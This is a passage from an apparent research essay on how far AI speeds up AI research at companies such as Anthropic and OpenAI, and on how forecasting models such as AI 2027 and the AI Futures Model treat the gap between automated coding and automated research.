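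OpenAI's success rates look better for the agents at the 50% level. If the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, and the two groups of tasks have rough midpoints of three and six hours, agents would have succeeded half the time on tasks of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That length would have doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The calculation uses only two success rates for each month and estimated task lengths, so it cannot establish that the doubling times differ. It does suggest rapid progress on real work, starting from a much lower level.

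Naam's result and this one can both be right, because an agent may become able to finish longer tasks while still making too many mistakes on short ones to succeed 80% of the time. His 80% measure suits full automation better, since reliability matters a great deal when people stop checking the work. The 50% measure is more relevant to research in which failed attempts take little time or compute and are easy to recognise.

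Final scores on TasteVal grew slowly even though the agents had a clear score throughout, so a lack of feedback cannot have been the cause. This slow growth suggests that results become harder to improve as they approach what a small experiment can achieve, more than it suggests a lasting gap.

Agents' progress on work without a clear score may only lag behind their progress on scored work, and the evidence for this is strongest when someone else has set the question. Hiding the score on TasteVal reduced an old model's multiplier and a newer one's by similar proportions, and METR's rating of AI-designed evaluations rose within a year. The evidence is thin, but neither result suggests that progress stops without a clear score. For this kind of work, a lag of several months seems more likely than a permanent limit.

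The shadow evaluation measures agents' performance on open-ended research at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether they are improving. The agents failed to judge when a hypothesis deserved a better test and when a project needed a new direction, which are among the skills that existing rewards cover least. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the method on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If missing rewards cause these failures, they should persist even as TasteVal multipliers keep rising. If the agents' progress on these skills is only delayed, the newer agents should recover from failed hypotheses noticeably better than Opus 4.8 did.

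## How much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company can keep deciding when a project needs a new direction and hand over much of the remaining work to the agents they already have. AI development could therefore speed up a great deal before anyone automates research taste. Estimates of how much it has already sped up vary widely, partly because people use "speed-up" for three different quantities.

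### Faster tasks, faster researchers and faster progress

A task speed-up compares the time needed with and without AI for one piece of work, such as writing the script that removes menu text from the Zulu pages. A researcher's speed-up, often called uplift, compares how much one person achieves in a month with and without AI. A speed-up in overall progress compares how quickly the company's models improve. The speed-up is usually smaller for a researcher than for a single task, and smaller still for the company's overall progress.

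Amdahl's law describes the step from tasks to researchers. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work in a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 hours and is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

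Making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because they still share the same GPUs. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.2 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

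### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa tries to estimate the real gain for a researcher who spent half the working day coding before AI.

Kwa's analysis suggests that the speed-up is larger than the factor of 1.8 given by Amdahl's law. The law assumes that each piece of thinking needs a fixed amount of code. If so, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became, because the rest of the work would have limited it. An eightfold rise implies that researchers found uses for the extra code, perhaps by running several experiments where they would once have thought longer about which one to run. A standard economic model that allows such trade-offs puts the speed-up at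 $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. This estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, but falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than trivial code.

The calculation depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, Kwa's range for the researcher's speed-up drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, one of Kwa's examples from METR. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey because a person can finish tasks much faster without producing much more that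 the team wants.

Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times for researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. But if most of the extra code is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise in code isn't evidence against a strict bottleneck, and the true speed-up could be well below two.

### Timing people on the same task

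Measuring researchers directly should be more reliable than counting lines of code, but it has become difficult. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%, though the developers believed the tools had sped them up by about the same amount. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

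METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

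This gain comes from replacing one model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task had a clear score and somebody else had chosen it, and agents do best under those conditions. If the same gain applied to 60% of a researcher's job and the rest did not change, the researcher would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Which research work OpenAI hands to agents

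OpenAI's September account covers the whole research job, though it measures activity better than results. By mid-August, agents at the company ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

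The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, reaching a record in August. The company's compute had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Agents spend most of their effort on research and infrastructure code, and their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs has grown quickly. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Very little of what agents write is still high-level planning. People set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide which systems to scale up. Over the preceding six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

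In OpenAI's November follow-up, which is also the source of the previous section's success rates, agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Both are implementation work, so some of what still slows researchers down is ordinary engineering rather than research taste.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an example of this direction, in which a researcher gave Sol, the larger model, a "fairly under-specified prompt" for post-training GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the company's smaller models. The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose GPUs, launch the training script and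 verify that everything was running correctly. One OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt that recipe to a smaller model and run the job, which Liu estimated would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Saving four weeks of senior researchers' time is valuable, and Luna is good evidence that agents can speed up implementation. But it is very little evidence that they can make the hard choices in a recipe well, because the company had already settled most of them.

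### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

None of these measures shows how much faster the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

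The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4, either because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

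METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is now 90% faster than before and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's estimate from lines of code is similar, but the agreement justifies only limited confidence because each estimate relies on at least one guess.

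Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), grants that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well, which would make some of the apparent doubling a one-time gain.

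The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, for which companies also have the most training rewards. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. Models could improve twice as fast on checkable tasks while their research taste improves no faster than before. The assessment is better evidence that the pace of research can rise while people still supply the research taste. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

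Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

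The difference between one and a half and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a less certain estimate, centered slightly below two, and described a higher figure as plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) considers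 it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Several forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's assessment.

### Short tasks in real company work

Naam doubts that benchmark trends are a good guide to work inside companies. His comparison of task lengths at the 80% level, described in the previous section, also covers Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he gets a task length of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is smaller but still large, at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can mark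 as right or wrong, which leads their designers to avoid messy work.

Critics have replied that the index Naam extrapolates from may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks make an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of the rest to reach 50%. Naam's very short task lengths may therefore partly reflect how often researchers ask for something impossible.

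Task length also doesn't directly measure speed-up. Suppose a researcher gives agents three-hour tasks, the agents complete 46% of them (OpenAI's October estimate for tasks of two to four hours), and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result and does the failed tasks by hand. The average task then takes the researcher about 2.1 hours instead of three, a speed-up of 1.4. If checking took an hour and a half, the average would be about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than without the agents. A company can therefore move faster by supervising agents that are too unreliable to work alone, as long as checking is quick.

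### More experiments in place of better-chosen ones

Faster implementation can make up for weak judgment about which experiments to run. A team might have enough GPUs for 100 experiments a month but only enough people to implement 40. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, the team finds two improvements a month. If agents do the implementation, the team can run all 100 experiments and find five improvements, without anyone getting better at choosing experiments. Even if the extra experiments lowered the overall rate to one in 40, the team would still find an average of 2.5 a month.

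At 100 experiments the GPUs are fully used, so faster coding no longer helps, and the team needs more compute or better choices of experiments. The team must also use some of its compute for reruns, because a search through 100 experiments produces more results that look good by chance than a search through 40.

OpenAI may already be close to this limit. In August, new security restrictions cut the GPUs allocated to one class of its models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently already had other uses for the hardware. The company also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

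The limit also rises as companies buy more hardware. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers became no more productive. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast while people still chose the directions.

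Large experiments reach the limit much sooner. The GPU time for 100 of the small pre-training experiments that Wang and colleagues logged would be enough for only four of their RL experiments. A team that can run only four experiments a month depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

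## How forecasting models treat the gap between automated coding and automated research

Several forecasting models estimate how long companies will still need people to choose experiments after coding is automated. They usually measure this as the gap between two milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) arrives when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when the company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of the models account for slow and weak feedback only indirectly, through guesses about an automated coder's research taste and how fast that taste will improve.

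### AI 2027: a four-year gap crossed in four months

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. One of its supporting documents, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The superhuman coder is a stricter milestone than AC. A company that reached it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder.

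They began by asking how long people would need to cross the gap without help from AI and without extra hardware.

| What the first superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 15% | None |
| Skills that new training tasks could teach at similar cost | 25% | About 2 years |
| Skills that would take much more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

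They simplified this to a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. They then estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast and a superhuman researcher 25 times as fast. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage as the work gets done, a four-year gap takes

$$t = \int_0^4 \frac{dx}{5 \cdot 5^{x/4}} \approx 0.40 \text{ years}$$

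The median gap in their simulations was 0.3 years, a little lower mainly because some simulations had no gap. The 90th percentile was just under a year. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assumed that training research skill would probably take people years, and expected superhuman coders to help do it in months. The result depends on the multipliers as much as on the four years. With multipliers of 2 and 5, the same gap would take 1.3 years.

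Weak feedback appears in the table's last row. One of their examples of a missing scientific advance was new training methods, which might be needed because research is harder to evaluate than code. They also acknowledged that developers might be unable to build training tasks such as predicting which research directions will succeed, because those tasks lack correct answers. But they thought the methods that worked for coding might carry over, since much of a superhuman coder's work is also hard to check, such as writing clean code that captures what a scientist intended.

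Slow feedback limits how much automated coding can speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would become about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still wait for experiments and discuss the results. *AI 2027* also argued, in a passage that *TastyBench* quotes, that progress would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless AI got better at choosing experiments.

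### The separate allowance for missing feedback

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. They started from an agent that could do month-long coding projects with tests and clear instructions, then added time for it to learn to work from a vague description without tests, which they called the "feedback loops" gap. Lifland's median for this gap was 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Jurkovic's was 3. The FutureSearch forecasters estimated 18.3 months, with an 80% interval from 1.7 to 58.

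Jurkovic based part of the estimate on METR's tests. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best agent succeeded at messy tasks at a rate that agents had reached on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Jurkovic also expected practice on very long projects to close about half of the gap before anyone worked on it directly. Lifland was less sure, because progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected.

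Lifland and Jurkovic's model is the only one discussed here that includes a separate estimate for missing feedback. They place this obstacle before the superhuman coder milestone, so in their forecast it delays automated coding as well as automated research. If they are right, a company that has fully automated its coding will already have solved part of the problem of training without clear rewards, and the remaining gap to automated research will be shorter.

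### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced these estimates with a single simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, $E = C \times S$, where $C$ is the compute used for training and $S$ is software efficiency. Doubling $S$ halves the compute needed to train an equally good model.

**Coding automation** comes first. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, until it can do all of them. Extra coders working in parallel have diminishing returns, so 100 times as much coding labour has about the same effect as a 10-fold increase in speed.

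**Experiments** need both coding labour and compute. The model combines them as

$$X = \left(\alpha\, C_x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $X$ is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, $C_x$ is experiment compute and $L$ is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much compute matters. The median value of $\rho$ is about −0.155, which means that unlimited coding labour cannot fully make up for a shortage of GPUs.

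**Research taste**, $T$, multiplies the value of those experiments. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, has a taste of 3.7 in the December version. An AI's taste rises with effective compute. AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then faster.

**Software progress** then follows

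$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \cdot T \cdot X$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the cycle repeats.

In this model, the time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AI's taste is when it reaches AC, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Taste also determines whether progress can keep accelerating after SAR without more compute. If $m$ is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, each doubling of the speed-up takes

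$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. The December medians were 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations $b$ was below 1 and progress accelerated on the strength of taste alone, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

The group estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other metrics. Such data cover only abilities that have some kind of score. If AI improves more slowly at work that nobody can score, the estimate is too high, and nothing else in the model would correct it.

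### One run from AC to SAR

The following run uses Kokotajlo's median values from August 2026 and the version of the model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

1. Suppose the AI has a median researcher's taste when it reaches AC. Lifland and Jurkovic expected at least this of the first superhuman coder.
2. Kokotajlo gives the top researcher 4 times the median researcher's taste, so the AI's taste has to double twice.
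3. Under his parameters, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate, taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI therefore has to gain 16 points.
4. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts current growth at 15 points a year. At that pace the gap would take 13 months.
5. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding 2 times as productive and that AC corresponds to 20 times. The tenfold increase is worth about 3.2 times as much coding speed. If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula for experiments, the company gets through them about 1.7 times as fast as today.
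6. If software and compute each supply half of the 15 points, software's share rises from 7.5 to 13 points a year. The total is then 20.5, and the gap shrinks to 9 months.

The run leaves out two effects of the AI's progress: better taste would speed up software research, and ideas would become harder to find. These effects roughly cancel in Kokotajlo's median case, since $b$ falls below 1 in about half of his simulations. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

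| Assumption changed | Time from AC to SAR |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Automated coding brings no further speed-up | 13 months |
| Taste doubles every 4.6 points, as on TasteVal since December 2025 | 5 months |
| Taste doubles every 15.7 points, as on TasteVal before then | 18 months |
| The AI starts with half a median researcher's taste | 14 months |
| The AI starts with a top researcher's taste | None |

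Weak feedback could plausibly make an AI's taste both start low and improve slowly. An AI that started with half the median taste and doubled it every 15.7 points would take 2.3 years to get from automated coding to automated research. A much longer gap would require taste to improve very slowly while the AI's other abilities kept rising quickly. Some sceptics expect this to happen with choosing problems, the part of taste that TasteVal does not test.

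### Putting TasteVal's rate into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling per 8 points with their own estimate of one per 4.6. Across 10,000 simulations, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, moved up from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

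The change is so large because of the formula for $b$. If the December median for $m$ rises by the same proportion, from 0.248 to 0.43, $b$ falls from 1.2 to 0.83. Each doubling then takes 17% less time than the last, instead of 20% more.

The result needs several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, per index point, as it does on tasks with one GPU and quick, reliable scores.
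- The trend since December 2025 continues.
- Skills that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as those it does.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and say they are upper bounds if the unmeasured skills improve more slowly. Anyone who thinks research taste is hard to train would reject the assumption about unmeasured skills, so the exercise cannot settle whether it is hard to train. The estimate of 4.6 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 that includes the 8 points Kokotajlo was already using. The exercise is better evidence that the forecast is sensitive to this parameter than that the new value is right.

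### Models that leave out research taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa published in February 2026, has eight:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E_{1/2})\big)$$

Here $L$ is now human labour, $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which it has automated half of them. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. People do only the tasks that remain, so when AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute.

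Kwa considers early research taste continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores taste beyond that level. His model therefore doesn't separate taste from engineering and has no distinct gap between AC and SAR, but the last tasks take a long time to automate. Going from 90% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of $e^{2.4/v}$, which is between 36 and 24,000 for Kwa's range of $v$. Effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year in the model. If that rate held, going from 90% to 99% would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

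The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032. The parameter $v$ would include any slowdown in automating the last tasks because nobody can check them, along with slowdowns from every other cause. Kwa also made several deliberately cautious choices, such as never letting AI reach full automation in his model.

Davidson and Eth's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with research already automated, so it doesn't cover the gap between automated coding and automated research. It examines whether automated research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of hardware. A common test in such work is $r$, the growth in software efficiency relative to growth in the research effort behind it. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes faster than the last.

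*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines when AI could sustain faster algorithmic progress by itself. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, this would require each point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 17%, but the paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%. The paper leaves research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn add it to the analysis. They calculate that, if TasteVal's rate holds, each point also makes experimental compute about 16% more productive.

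With that addition, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the paper's range of estimates, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Failing to automate the last part of research could therefore prevent the acceleration, even if AI were very good at the rest.

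The next table compares how three of the models treat feedback.

| Model | Where the gap enters | Slow feedback | Work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecasts | Human-only time, shortened by AI | Limits the speed-up from coding | Has its own gap before the superhuman coder, and is one reason for a long gap afterwards |
| AI Futures Model | Taste at AC and its rate of improvement | Enters through scarce experiment compute | Hidden in the taste parameters |
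| METR's simpler model | Slow automation of the last tasks | Enters through compute | Hidden in the speed of automation |

### Objections to the models and the replies

An error in Lifland and Jurkovic's code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved their median forecast by about nine months. The AI Futures Project also found that the original model had not properly allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. The December model put the superhuman coder three to five years later, and much of that difference came from fixing such problems.

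Another criticism concerns time horizons, which the December model used to predict AC. METR points out that changing one parameter, how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, and in August it gave most weight to coding uplift instead. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Going from Kokotajlo's current uplift of 2 to 20 takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, AC arrives in May 2028; at eight months, it would arrive in mid-2029.

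The model also treats human taste roughly, averaging it across researchers although a few of the best may set directions for everyone else. The modellers wanted to change this but ran out of time. They also leave out the possibility that people and AI have complementary strengths, in which case a company might keep its best researchers even after an AI matched them on average. They assume that every step up the scale of human ability multiplies taste by the same factor. A survey of 12 people supports this assumption within the human range, but nobody knows whether it holds far above that range.

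The objection most relevant to feedback is that research taste comes from experience. People develop it by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves with effective compute, regardless of how many experiments the AI has learned from or how informative they were. Correcting this could move the forecast either way. Automated coding would let agents run many more small experiments, which might improve their taste faster. But if taste for large training runs comes only from large training runs, automated coding would not help much.

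The simulation assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks a data shortage could lengthen timelines a bit where synthetic data is hard to rely on, and he has partly allowed for this outside the model. In December, this adjustment and a general allowance for unknown mistakes moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo considers inefficient learning one of the more plausible limits of current AI, but he thinks that much longer and more varied RL tasks, together with data from every deployed agent, could be enough to automate almost all AI research.

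Forecasters have since given more attention to delays from work that has to happen in sequence. Kokotajlo noted in December that the model treated experiment compute, not waiting time, as the bottleneck. The August version added the time needed to retrain a model before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast progress after AC less likely. To account for unknown delays, Halstead also requires at least six months between AC and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task in a quarter of his simulations.

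### How the forecasts changed during 2026

Forecasts for automated coding moved to earlier dates twice before November. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were doubling faster than they had estimated and that coding agents had become much more useful. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
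|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo also gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, about a year after his median for an automated coder (AC). Lifland's range was far wider, with a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

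On 10 November, days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. It took the assessment to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

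They used several methods to predict SAR:

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

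These methods predict SAR directly, so they do not measure the gap from AC. The earliest date is the least secure. In the simulations that pass the filter, AI typically had a median researcher's taste by September 2026, which explains part of the speed-up in the model. But METR's assessment found that people still supplied the research taste at Anthropic. If the speed-up came mostly from easier implementation, the filter kept simulations that overstate AI's research taste, and SAR would come later than predicted. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

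The TasteVal results partly support the filtered simulations, because the best models already choose experiments better than the human experts did when the score is clear. They don't show whether the same models have a median researcher's taste when nobody supplies a problem or a score. The method that extrapolates recent growth in taste has the same weakness, because it has no separate growth rate for skills without a score.

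Others reacted more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Patel, despite his doubts about how efficiently models learn, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

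Some forecasts are much longer, although most predate this evidence. Kwa's estimate of late 2032 for 99% automation is from February. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The AI Futures Project doubts that most experts have thought much about such forecasts, because answers in the survey also changed greatly depending on whether a question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.
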